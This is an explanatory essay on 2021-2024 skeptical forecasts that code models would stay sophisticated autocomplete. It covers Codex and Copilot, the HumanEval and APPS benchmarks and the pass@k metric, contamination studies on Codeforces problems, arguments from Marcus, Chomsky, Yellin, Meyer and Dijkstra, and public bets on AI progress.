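# Skeptical forecasts that code models would remain sophisticated autocomplete

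## What code models could do in 2021 and how they were tested

A code model is a language model trained on source code as well as ordinary text, which people use to write or change programs. These models first reached a wide public in the summer of 2021, and over the next two years researchers, programmers and commentators argued about how capable they would become. Many expected them to stall early and remain a sophisticated autocomplete, able to finish snippets but not to reach contest-level skill, repair real software projects or write large correct programs. Some skeptics set dates for their predictions and bet money on them. In the best-known bet, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, predicted that in 2029 no AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a natural-language description.

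In July 2021, OpenAI described a model that wrote a correct short Python function on the first try a little under three times in ten. It solved almost no programming contest problems. Extra training on short functions raised its success rate on them to nearly four in ten.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a run of spaces. During training, the model processes a very large amount of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that may run into the billions, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. To produce new text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

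Code models predict what text comes next, as autocomplete on a phone does. That similarity doesn't settle how much a model must learn to predict well. Howard (2021), in *Is GitHub Copilot a blessing, or a curse?*, points out that to predict whether "hot" should be followed by "day" or "dog", a model has to use the rest of the sentence. Similarly, if a file contains a function's name and a comment saying what the function should do, a model that has learned something about what programs mean will predict the next line better than one that has learned only spelling.

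The training objective rewards likeness to existing code, and a lot of existing code is mediocre. Howard, who had helped develop the method of adapting general language models to particular tasks, thought he was getting poor code because the model reproduced what average programmers write, whether or not it was correct. OpenAI's researchers also reported that when the code already in a file contained subtle bugs, their model wrote worse code than it was capable of writing, and that this gap grew with the size of the model.

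### Codex and GitHub Copilot

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built Codex. The company took models of the GPT-3 family, with up to 12 billion parameters, and continued training them on 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Codex was still a next-token predictor and would keep writing after it had finished a function, so the researchers had to cut off its output whenever it began a new function or class.

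On 29 June 2021, shortly before the paper came out, GitHub (2021) launched a technical preview of Copilot, an editor extension that ran on a production version of Codex and suggested "whole lines or entire functions". A programmer typed a function's name and a docstring (a comment describing what a Python function does), Copilot showed a suggested body in grey, and the programmer pressed Tab to accept it.

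Copilot did not run the code it suggested. When it later went on general release, ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* quoted GitHub's warning that the code "may not always work, or even make sense", and that the tool could hold only a very limited context.

### What people meant by "autocomplete"

Programmers had used completion tools for years before GitHub launched Copilot in 2021. KDnuggets' *GitHub Copilot and the Rise of AI Language Models in Programming Automation* (2021) pointed out that one of them, TabNine, already ran on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. So the press immediately compared Copilot to autocomplete. Visual Studio Magazine (2021) compared it with IntelliSense and IntelliCode, Microsoft's existing completion features, and VentureBeat's *GitHub launches Copilot to power pair programming with AI* likened it to the Gmail feature that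 suggests the rest of a sentence. A day after the launch, Tech Brew (2021) noted skeptics on Twitter who saw little more than "autocomplete in disguise".

Calling Copilot autocomplete was often a description rather than a forecast. A writer in Communications of the ACM called it "a smart autocomplete for developers" while predicting that such tools would transform programming. Taft (2021), in *GitHub Copilot*, quotes the analyst Jason Bloomberg, who called Copilot the next generation of autocomplete but also said its most interesting property was that it typically wrote original code.

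About a week after Copilot's launch, How-To Geek called it "essentially a glorified autocomplete" because it looked only at the current file. It could not see how the rest of the program used the code, propose an architecture, or produce a cohesive system. These criticisms were accurate in July 2021, but they were about the product, and engineers can give a product access to more files without any new idea about how models learn.

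In the GZERO Media interview *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, Marcus says language models are "basically like auto complete on steroids" because they analyse relations between words, whereas understanding would require relations between concepts or things in the world. This claim about how the models work implies a limit on what they can do, which is a prediction that later models could falsify. A person who called Copilot autocomplete because its suggestions appeared in grey and vanished at a keystroke had made no such prediction.

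Even in 2021, the label "autocomplete" hid large differences in skill between code models. Chen and colleagues gave the largest free TabNine model the same test as Codex, and it scored about as well as a Codex model with 12 million parameters, a thousandth the size of the largest Codex model.

### From matching text to running tests

Researchers had usually scored generated code with BLEU, which counts the stretches of text that the code shares with a reference solution. BLEU works badly for programs because two correct solutions can look completely different, and one wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches the reference. Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect Codex programs overlapped heavily.

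The HumanEval benchmark tests models by running the code they write. It has 164 Python problems, each with a function header, a docstring and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which run the function on an input and compare the output with the right answer. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because the training data covered much of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories already held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces. A model trained on the answers may only be reproducing them, a problem known as contamination.

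The problems vary widely in difficulty. A single attempt by the largest Codex had a 0.9 probability of passing when the problem asked for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. The probability was 0.17 for a function that sums the odd elements in even positions, and 0.005 for one that undoes a given scrambling that rotates groups of three characters in a string.

### The pass@k score

Since the output is random, a model may fail a problem once and solve it on the next attempt. The standard score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Making exactly k attempts and looking at the outcome gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues generated a larger number n of programs per problem (200 in their experiments), counted the number c that passed, and computed

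pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain only failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success.

If a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 pass, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30 for a single attempt. For five attempts, 21 of the 252 ways to choose 5 programs from the 10 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler calculation 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 gives 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that this kind of estimate is biased. If all 10 programs fail on a second problem, that problem scores 0 for any k, and the averages over the two problems are 0.15 for one attempt and 0.46 for five.

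Extra attempts help a great deal, then, on problems the model solves sometimes, and do nothing for a problem it never solves. These are the HumanEval results that Chen and colleagues published in 2021:

| Model | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| TabNine, largest free model | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
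| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

GPT-Neo and GPT-J are open models whose training text included some code. GPT-3, without the extra training on code, solved none of the problems. Codex-S is Codex trained further on correct standalone functions, which resemble the test problems more closely than the average GitHub file. The paper's abstract gives Codex's score with 100 attempts per problem as 70.2%, slightly below the figure in the results table.

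The 72% success rate in the right-hand column depends on knowing which of the 100 programs is correct, which the benchmark's tests reveal. A programmer waiting for a suggestion usually has no tests. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the attempt to which Codex-S had given the highest average probability per token, the success rate was 44.5%. The model could therefore write a correct program for many more problems than it could reliably answer with a single suggestion, so skeptics and enthusiasts could both quote the paper accurately.

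*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) states that a strong student fresh from an introductory course would be expected to solve a larger share of programming problems than Codex. It reports that scores rose smoothly with model size but fell steeply as docstrings chained more operations. Codex's scores were soon surpassed. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a later OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, at 47.0% with one attempt per problem and 92.1% with a hundred.

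### APPS, the harder test

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, had published a much tougher benchmark in May of that year, and some of the bets about code models later used it. APPS contains 10,000 problems from sites where programmers practise and compete, half for training and half for testing. The descriptions average 293 words, and most problems call for a complete program rather than a single function. They come in three levels:

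- Introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string, suit a programmer with a year or two of experience.
- Interview problems are of the kind that companies set for job candidates, and may involve trees or graphs.
- Competition problems match the hardest school and university contests.

Hendrycks and colleagues reported two scores. The test-case average is the share of individual tests a model's programs pass, with partial credit. Strict accuracy is the share of problems on which the program passes every test. GPT-Neo, after training on the APPS problems, passed 14.7% of the introductory tests but fully solved only 3.9% of the introductory problems. Strict accuracy is the one that matters for a claim about working software, and in 2021 it looked like this (the Codex rows come from Chen and colleagues):

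| Model | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.20% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| GPT-Neo, trained on APPS | 3.90% | 0.57% | 0.00% |
| Codex, one attempt | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| Codex, 1,000 attempts | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |

GPT-3 solved three of the 5,000 problems. The comparison is a bit unfair to Codex, which was not trained on APPS and ran at a setting better suited to many varied attempts than to one good one. Some of its programs were also correct but too slow. Counting programs whose only failures were timeouts raises its score on interview-level problems, with 1,000 attempts, from 3.7% to 7.9%.

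A more practical procedure did nearly as well as those 1,000 attempts. Contest problem statements include a few sample inputs and outputs, so Chen and colleagues discarded every program that failed the samples and submitted one of those that remained. This solved 22.8% of introductory problems and 3.0% of competition problems without using the hidden tests, which programmers cannot see while writing their programs.

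From the competition-level results in 2021, a reader could fairly conclude that contest programming was a long way off, though the trend was harder to interpret. About 59% of GPT-3's programs for introductory problems contained syntax errors, which stop a program from running, compared with about 3% of GPT-Neo's, and Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that models were beginning to learn how to code. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) collects results showing that by 2023 GPT-4, with a prompting method called CodeChain, had reached 71.1%, 55.0% and 23.3% on the three difficulty levels.

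Even APPS was a test of small programs, though. The human solutions in it average 18 lines.

### Passing the tests and being correct

A test suite checks a program on a handful of inputs, and a wrong program can get all of them right. In his trial of Copilot, Howard asked for a function to bundle a folder into an archive and "optionally compress" it. Copilot wrote a function that always compressed the archive, and a test that covered only a compressed archive. The test had a small mistake, but with that fixed, the function would have passed even though it didn't make compression optional.

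Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand whether programs that passed the APPS tests were correct. Some APPS problems have only two or three tests, and some of those require only a YES or NO answer, so a program can easily pass by luck. GPT-Neo passed 12 problems with two tests, but 8 of the 12 programs were wrong. Among its passing programs for problems with three tests, 1 in 6 was wrong. The paper correctly reports a false positive rate below 1%, since those 8 were among nearly 900 wrong programs the model wrote for two-test problems. But readers of a score need to know how many passing programs are correct, and for two-test problems only a third were. When a model rarely solves a problem, even a low false positive rate can account for a large share of its passes. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) also noted the high false positive rate of APPS.

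HumanEval had the same weakness in a milder form. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added a large number of automatically generated tests to it and found a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original tests. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) still uses the extended version, HumanEval+, and counts roughly 764 extra tests per problem. Tests can also reject a reasonable program if the problem description is vague and the tester had something else in mind. Chen and colleagues ran into this when they gathered training problems.

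A team led by Hammond Pearce found that Copilot produced vulnerable software 40% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *It's like GPT-3 but for code*. Ordinary tests don't cover such faults, so code that an attacker could exploit can still pass every test.

More tests can make it likelier that a program that passes is correct, but they usually can't prove it, since most programs accept far more inputs than anyone can try. Formal verification is a stronger standard that requires a machine-checked proof that a program meets a specification written in logic. *Proving the Coding Interview* (2025) applies this standard to the APPS problems by turning them into theorem statements in Lean, a language for writing such proofs.

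## 2021 to 2023: why skeptics expected code models to stall

Much of the skepticism about code models was a reply to people who expected AI to take over programming. In *The End of Programming*, Welsh (2023) predicted that trained AI systems would replace much conventional software, and that AI would generate the simple programs people still needed. Some skeptics answered with arguments about how language models work, while others tried the tools and reported what went wrong.

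### Forecasts, impossibility claims and descriptions

Only some of these replies were predictions. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus made a prediction about 10,000 lines of code for 2029. It specifies a date and a result, so it will turn out right or wrong.

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in the New York Times on 8 March 2023, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull wrote that machine understanding "cannot" arrive while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field. A claim of impossibility has no deadline, but a single counterexample refutes it. The condition that such programs dominate the field matters for scoring, because a skeptic who sees a counterexample can answer that engineers have changed the methods since.

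Some of the harshest statements described only the models then available. Language Log's *LLMs as coders?*, from mid-2023, reports a trial of Google's chatbot Bard on simple text editing and concludes that language models "can't be relied on even for very simple programming tasks". Whether or not that was right about Bard, the performance of models released in 2026 can't refute it.

The same skeptic could describe the limits of code models as permanent and, within months, as possibly temporary. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, posted his first reaction on the blog of Communications of the ACM. He called the tool game-changing, but wrote that its tendency to produce almost-right programs was "not a temporary limitation", because it followed from the statistical methods behind modern AI. *AI Does Not Help Programmers*,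 his later post, was harsher about the tools but more careful about the future. He tested GPT-4 in late May 2023, and Hackaday (2023) called the post recent on 8 June. Meyer limited his main verdict to "the current state of the technology", warned that people easily mistake teething problems for fundamental limits, and said he would be interested to be proven wrong.

### Form without understanding

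A language model learns from text, and text shows which words people put together but not what they were talking about. Several skeptics concluded that a model can learn how good writing looks without learning what any of it means. The slogan for this view, "stochastic parrots", comes from the title of a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) cites that paper for the broader point that language models may seem to reason in sophisticated ways when they are exploiting shallower heuristics. Marcus made a similar point when he said that language models relate words to each other, not concepts.

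Chomsky and colleagues based their skepticism on the difference between predicting and explaining. Someone holding an apple can predict that it will fall if they let go. To explain the fall, they must also identify gravity as the cause and recognize that the apple would not have fallen without it. In their view, machine learning produces descriptions and predictions but posits no causal mechanisms. They also argued that a child works out the grammar of a language from very little speech, whereas a model needs hundreds of terabytes of text. A model, they said, would learn a language that no human could acquire just as easily as a real one. They concluded that these programs have "ineradicable defects".

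Chomsky and colleagues made at least one claim in the essay that anyone could check. They wrote that a model may well read "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people, by analogy with sentences such as "John ate".

They conceded at once, however, that such programs can be helpful in some narrow domains, including programming, and Fortune (2023), reporting on the essay, likewise wrote that chatbots may be useful for writing code. The essay used the phrase "super-autocomplete" only for the way ChatGPT summarized standard arguments about ethics. A model that wins programming contests would therefore contradict the essay only if winning them requires explanation in the sense used there, and the essay did not say that it does. Within days, Aaronson noted in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that many AI experts who opposed the technology were refusing to defend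 the essay.

*Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (December 2021) applied the argument to code and proposed a test. If a model has some understanding of what code means, it should be able to learn to execute code, or work out what a given program will do when it runs. According to the paper, the model appeared to rely on patterns it had seen before. Yet even the smallest models wrote syntactically correct Python about 80% of the time, and the larger ones more than 90%. One would expect a system that imitates form to write correct syntax but have a poor grasp of what programs do. The paper also allows for a less damning explanation of wrong programs, that the model may have misread the English description.

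The skeptics' argument was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2021, but it left open whether better prediction would bring some understanding with it. The execution test makes this disagreement concrete by checking whether models trained on text can trace programs accurately. If they learn to do so, the argument loses its main support in code. The test doesn't apply to skeptics who define understanding so that no behavior could demonstrate it, because they have made no forecast about programs.

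### Rare cases

Marcus's letter to Elon Musk centers on a different complaint. Marcus wrote it around the end of May 2022, judging by an update of 7 June that dates it to a week earlier. Musk had just said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029. Marcus took AGI to mean flexible and general intelligence, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's.

Marcus pointed out that developers have enormous amounts of data about everyday situations, and that good results there make the whole problem look easier than it is. There are a great many unusual situations, but each is rare, so there is little data about any of them. People handle these situations by reasoning from incomplete information, which he argued systems that depend on data do not do.

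His examples came from driving. Self-driving cars did well in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggled with snow, and a Tesla in "summon" mode had recently driven into a parked jet worth $3 million. He described Tesla's approach as "glorified hash-table-like lookup", meaning that the system retrieves stored answers instead of working out new ones.

Marcus didn't spell out how this applied to code, although his forecast about 10,000 lines appears later in the same letter. The computer scientist Daniel Yellin did, in *The Premature Obituary of Programming* (Communications of the ACM, February 2023). He noted that models learn from existing code, while hardware and programming frameworks keep changing. When a new framework appears, nobody has yet written the programs from which a model could learn it. Yellin asked how many quantum computing programs deep learning was producing, and concluded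 that deep learning systems would not be able to write programs for new machine architectures or frameworks, or solve new real-world problems. A company's private systems pose a similar difficulty, because few examples exist outside the company. Yellin also worried that once models wrote most new code, the repositories used for training would lose the variety that many different programmers give them.

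Meyer found a small example of this when ChatGPT used the keyword "do" instead of "loop" for loops in Eiffel, a much rarer language than Python. In his first post for Communications of the ACM, he dismissed the error as the sort that the tool would learn to avoid.

The skeptics were right that these models depended heavily on their data. Without extra training on code, GPT-3 had solved none of the problems in HumanEval. But Yellin's conclusion also assumes that a model can learn a framework only from examples in its training data. A programmer can learn a new framework by reading the manual. If a model could do the same while working on a task, the missing examples would matter much less.

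Yellin's claim is easy to test by checking whether a model can write working programs with a framework that appeared after its training data ended. But he was describing the methods then in use, so success with different methods would not refute his claim about those methods. Marcus also hedged. He wrote that he did not consider outliers "a literally unsolvable problem", only one without a known robust solution, and that the field would have to move past its heavy dependence on deep learning. His argument therefore explains why he doubted that AI would get there by 2029, but it does not rule out researchers finding the missing ideas in time.

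### Errors that pile up with length

The best measurement supporting the skeptics came from OpenAI. Chen and colleagues tested how well Codex handled longer descriptions by creating artificial problems whose length they could control. They wrote 13 building blocks, each with one line of English and one line of Python that changes a string in a fixed way. One block converts the string to lowercase, another removes every third character, and another reverses the word order. The researchers made longer problems by joining several of the English lines into one docstring and the matching lines of code into one solution.

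Each operation is easy, and chaining them requires no new idea. Chen and colleagues remarked that a human programmer who can handle a chain of two operations should be able to handle a chain of any length, but Codex's share of correct programs fell by a factor of roughly two to three with each added operation.

A pass rate that falls by a factor of 2 or 3 with each added operation soon becomes very low. Suppose a model passes 60% of the time on a single operation (an invented figure). After five more operations, its pass rate would be just under 2% if each one halved it, and about 0.25% if each one cut it to a third. A 10,000-line program involves far more than six operations, so by the same arithmetic its pass rate would be close to zero.

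The same researchers found that Codex mixed up which operation belonged to which variable. They asked for a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of x, y, z and w. Codex added 3 to y and subtracted 4 from x, but left w unchanged and returned only the product of z and w. Each line looks plausible, but the program never uses the first two values it computes.

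Skeptics had good reason to take the experiment seriously, and within months *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* cited the exponential fall. The general worry was much older. *AI for software engineering* (Meyer, 2025) recalls Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 observation that for a system with many modules to work, each module must be almost certain to be correct.

The result is hard to dispute as a description of Codex. Turning it into a forecast requires two assumptions that the 2021 data could not establish. The first is that the factor stays about the same in later models, although the experiment measured only one model. The second is that later models, like Codex, write the program in one go, without running it and repairing what fails. If both held, models would remain unable to write long, correct programs from a prose description. Chen and colleagues did not predict this,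 and presented the limits of Codex as information about the hazards of using it.

### Old problems and new ones

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and advertised its results on standardized exams and other tests. That month Horace He, who had helped create the APPS benchmark, tried the model on the easiest Codeforces problems. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. In a tweet that Roberts and colleagues reproduce, he wrote that he suspected contamination, "at least on codeforces".

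Twenty problems are a small sample, but luck is not a good explanation for such a clean split. If the two groups were equally hard, the chance that a model solving ten of the twenty problems would solve exactly the ten older ones is 1 in C(20, 10), or about 1 in 185,000. But the recent problems might have been harder, even though Codeforces put them in the same category.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, tested GPT-4 on easy coding problems from different times in 2021, because its training data ended in September of that year. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* reports that the model could regularly solve problems from before 5 September and solved none from after 12 September. A change in difficulty is unlikely to explain this difference, since it would have had to happen in the same week that the training data ended. They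 also gave GPT-4 the title of a Codeforces problem, and it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, with the round number off by one. GPT-4 had no access to the internet, so it must have memorized the link.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that a model's score on old problems may measure memory, and that OpenAI's method for catching this was weak. OpenAI had taken three random 50-character stretches from each test question and looked for exact matches in the training text, a check that would miss a question with changed names and numbers. Their broader conclusion was that memorization is a spectrum: even when a model has not seen a particular exam question, it has seen many similar ones, and can get by with much shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. On that view, even an exam with no questions from the training text is weak evidence of how a model will do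 in a real job.

They acknowledged that the discovery did not show OpenAI's published Codeforces score was inflated, because OpenAI had used recent problems and GPT-4 had performed very poorly on them. But the discovery cast doubt on the other benchmarks, for which nobody could easily separate old questions from new ones.

Later in 2023, Roberts and colleagues repeated the comparison on a large scale, with 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They asked GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to solve each problem, and counted how often the problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories. If the models were relying on memory, they should have solved frequently mentioned problems more often, but only among problems from before the cutoff.

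For GPT-4, before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of mentions was associated with a 4.5% rise in the odds of passing a test. After the cutoff, the association disappeared. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the association was smaller before the cutoff and no longer statistically significant after it.

Roberts and colleagues also used Project Euler, a site with mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. The effect of GitHub mentions on GPT-4 was much larger for these puzzles, at 47.8%, and neither model solved any of the 73 newest ones. The zero score is partly due to the setup, because the researchers asked for the final answer to each puzzle rather than a program that computes it, and remembering a number is far easier than calculating it unaided.

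The study also contains evidence that the models did more than remember. They did worse on harder Codeforces problems, even those released after the cutoff, whose solutions they could hardly have memorized. Roberts and colleagues took this as a sign that contamination influenced the models' results but did not fully determine them. They said they could not rule out a hidden factor that affected both a problem's exposure and the models' success.

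The finding by He and by Narayanan and Kapoor was sound, but it was about GPT-4, and none of them predicted that models would always fail on new problems. It gave others a fair way to test later models, using problems that appeared after the training data ended. If memory accounted for nearly all of the models' skill, they should never score highly on such problems.

Even in 2023, evidence of this kind went out of date quickly. An AI Snake Oil post mentions an exam question that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had reworded in a way that wouldn't fool a person, but ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 got it wrong. A reader commented that GPT-4 had answered the reworded question correctly every time.

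### Saying in prose what a program must do

The last argument is that ordinary language is too imprecise to determine a program, so the difficulty lies in the request and would remain even for a perfect programmer. The classic text for this argument, Dijkstra's *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), predates language models and attacks the hope that people would one day instruct computers in their native languages.

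Dijkstra thought that formal notation made programming easier and that a machine which understood English would make it harder, the reverse of what many people felt. Anyone who follows the few simple rules of a formal notation avoids many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in English. People call their own language natural, he wrote, because it lets them easily make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He pointed to the history of mathematics, which in his account got stuck in ancient Greece because it remained verbal and pictorial, and took off in Europe once people such as Vieta and Descartes had designed good symbols.

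He ended with what he called a gut feeling that such machines would be as difficult to make as to use. A code model that turns clear English descriptions into working programs counts against the claim that they are difficult to make, but it does not show that people can write clear descriptions.

Yellin cited Dijkstra and updated the argument. He observed that contest problems can be difficult but have relatively simple descriptions, whereas real systems are orders of magnitude harder to specify, and people discover some requirements only by trial and error. He also noted that Codex and its contemporaries relied heavily on sample inputs and outputs, which many programs lack. One of his examples, which a few pairs of inputs and outputs will not capture, was a program that checks the software on every server in a network and updates it wherever a newer version exists and the server's configuration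 allows it.

Yellin expected completion inside code editors to mature rapidly, and he thought code models would be useful in narrow domains with plenty of training code and tolerable consequences for mistakes. He predicted that their effects on programming would be more incremental than the headlines of the day suggested. This forecast is hard to score because he specified no result or year.

Meyer tried the problem on ChatGPT for his first post in Communications of the ACM. He listed a function's values for 0 through 5, which were the squares of those numbers, then gave 35 as the value for 6. ChatGPT still proposed squaring, and listed 36 for 6 among its examples. When he objected, it wrote a separate rule for each case. When he objected again, it produced a formula that impressed him, but readers pointed out that it did not fit all the values.

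Meyer's example shows two different failures. The values up to 5 fit many functions, so even a flawless programmer could have guessed wrong about 6. Meyer's general point was that no number of examples amounts to a specification. But he had stated the value for 6, and ChatGPT still got it wrong. Better models can fix this second failure. The first requires more information about what the user wants, which a model could ask for but could not supply by writing better code.

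The following spring, Meyer tested GPT-4 by deliberately giving it an incorrect version of binary search, the standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. GPT-4 explained the error well and, without being asked, offered a corrected program that contained a new bug. When Meyer pointed this out, it apologized and offered another version. He compared the tool to a cocky graduate student, widely read and quick to apologize but "sloppy and unreliable".

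In both posts Meyer insisted that software has to be right, whereas a translation or a marketing brochure can be nearly right and still be useful. Yellin wrote much the same. This was a fair account of the tools in 2023. The impossibility claim in Meyer's first post was only that statistical inference cannot guarantee a correct program. He expected wrong answers to become less likely but remain possible, so a model that wrote correct programs 999 times out of 1,000 would not refute him. Marcus's forecast would be easier to refute, since a model would only have to write bug-free code "reliably", without proof that it is correct.

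Meyer's argument allowed for adding the guarantee by other means. In 2023 he wrote that there was "no absolute reason" why AI tools could not take specification and verification into account, and he predicted a revival of both. By late 2025, he granted that people who know little about programming could get a working demo from an AI tool within days, which he called spectacular. He remained skeptical about professional software. Ordinary requirements, he argued, leave out details and contain small mistakes, and projects survive this because programmers apply common sense, whereas a tool that builds exactly what the requirements state will build the mistakes too. He proposed that AI draft formal specifications as well as code, that proof tools check whether the two agree, and that people supply the insight and common sense about what they want.

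## 2021 to 2024: the bets and forecasting questions

Marcus's prediction about 10,000 lines of code was one of five in a bet he offered Elon Musk, and under the terms he could be wrong about code and still win. In most public wagers from these years, the terms for winning similarly differ from the claim people remember.

### Marcus's offer to Elon Musk

In his 2022 letter, Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do five things: follow a movie and explain accurately what is going on, reliably answer questions about a novel, work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write large correct programs, and convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. He had adapted the list from one he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five, and Marcus would win otherwise.

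The prediction about code was that AI would not be able to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines", either "from natural language specification or by interactions with a non-expert user". Marcus added in brackets, "Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count."

Musk needed AI to complete three tasks to win, so the outcome of the bet would not settle whether Marcus was right about code. If AI could write flawless programs of any length but failed the movie, novel and kitchen tasks, Marcus would win the bet even though his coding prediction was false. He could also lose the bet without any AI having written a long program.

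Marcus proposed a stake of $100,000. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes the next three days. Vivek Wadhwa, who writes books about technology, matched the stake, and other supporters brought the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet online beside an older one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. Musk did not reply. Marcus had wanted to agree on the ground rules once Musk accepted, so he and Musk never chose a judge or a test to settle the bet.

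In June 2024, Marcus added a clarification to the letter saying that a single system must manage the three tasks. He called this obvious, and it is a natural reading of a bet about general intelligence. But his original rules hadn't mentioned it, and it makes the bet harder for him to lose. Musk could no longer win by pointing to one program that understands novels, another that formalizes proofs and a third that writes software. The clarification doesn't affect the coding prediction, because any one system could refute it.

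### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven events

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked on forecasting AI, offered a bet that people did accept. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, were answering a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author saw a chance of more than 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. They considered this strongly overstated, and bet that no more than one of these seven events would happen by a deadline:

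- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic fields.
- A lab trains a single model with more than 10^30 computing operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion from cloud providers.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS with one attempt per problem.
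- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot reliably washes dishes with an ordinary dishwasher and puts them away at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

For the coding event, Barnett and Besiroglu required a public document reporting strict accuracy, with no partial credit. They excluded results obtained by cheating, which they defined to include having test problems in the training data.

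They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026 and 3:1 odds in their own favor for 1 January 2030. Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the earlier deadline, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the later one and put up $1,500 against their $500.

The odds matter for what the bet reveals about anyone's beliefs. A person who risks an amount a to win an amount b breaks even when the probability of winning is

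a / (a + b)

Barnett and Besiroglu's side of the 2030 bet would break even with a 500 / (500 + 1,500), or 25%, chance of winning. Barnett put his chance of losing above 50%, but he took the bet because he thought it would pay on average. If he had put his chance of winning at 40% (an invented figure), the average gain would have been 0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500, or $300. So at least one of the two skeptics was claiming only that AI had a better than one in four chance of staying below these thresholds until 2030.

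Readers immediately noticed that Helm-Burger's side needed a probability above 75% to be worthwhile, so someone who agreed with the original post's 30% could refuse without contradicting themselves. Others objected that money would be worth little to a person who expected AI to upend the world before the payout. One reader complained that even the winner would have locked up money for eight years to gain 33%. Few takers came forward, but given these terms, that is poor evidence about how many people expected rapid progress.

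Barnett began to change his mind within months. In the summer of 2022, Google announced Minerva, a language model that did far better on MATH than any before it. Barnett lowered his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which are the break-even points. He thought the result mostly showed that the test was easier than he had assumed. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as difficult, and when he finally downloaded the problems, he found that many only required plugging numbers into a formula. The previous record, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, by then an old and small model.

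One reader argued that if a better method could raise the score so quickly, the models of April 2022 must already have had much of the ability, and Barnett should therefore expect AGI considerably sooner. Barnett moved his estimate by only a few years. The disagreement is hard to settle from the score alone, since a jump can mean that the test was easier or the models more capable than people had thought.

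On 4 November 2022, Barnett announced that he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Barnett doesn't mention GPT-4 in his retrospective, though the timing makes it a plausible trigger for his concession. He wrote that he had moved toward shorter timelines months earlier, and that the bet had been a bad one even for someone who expected slow progress.

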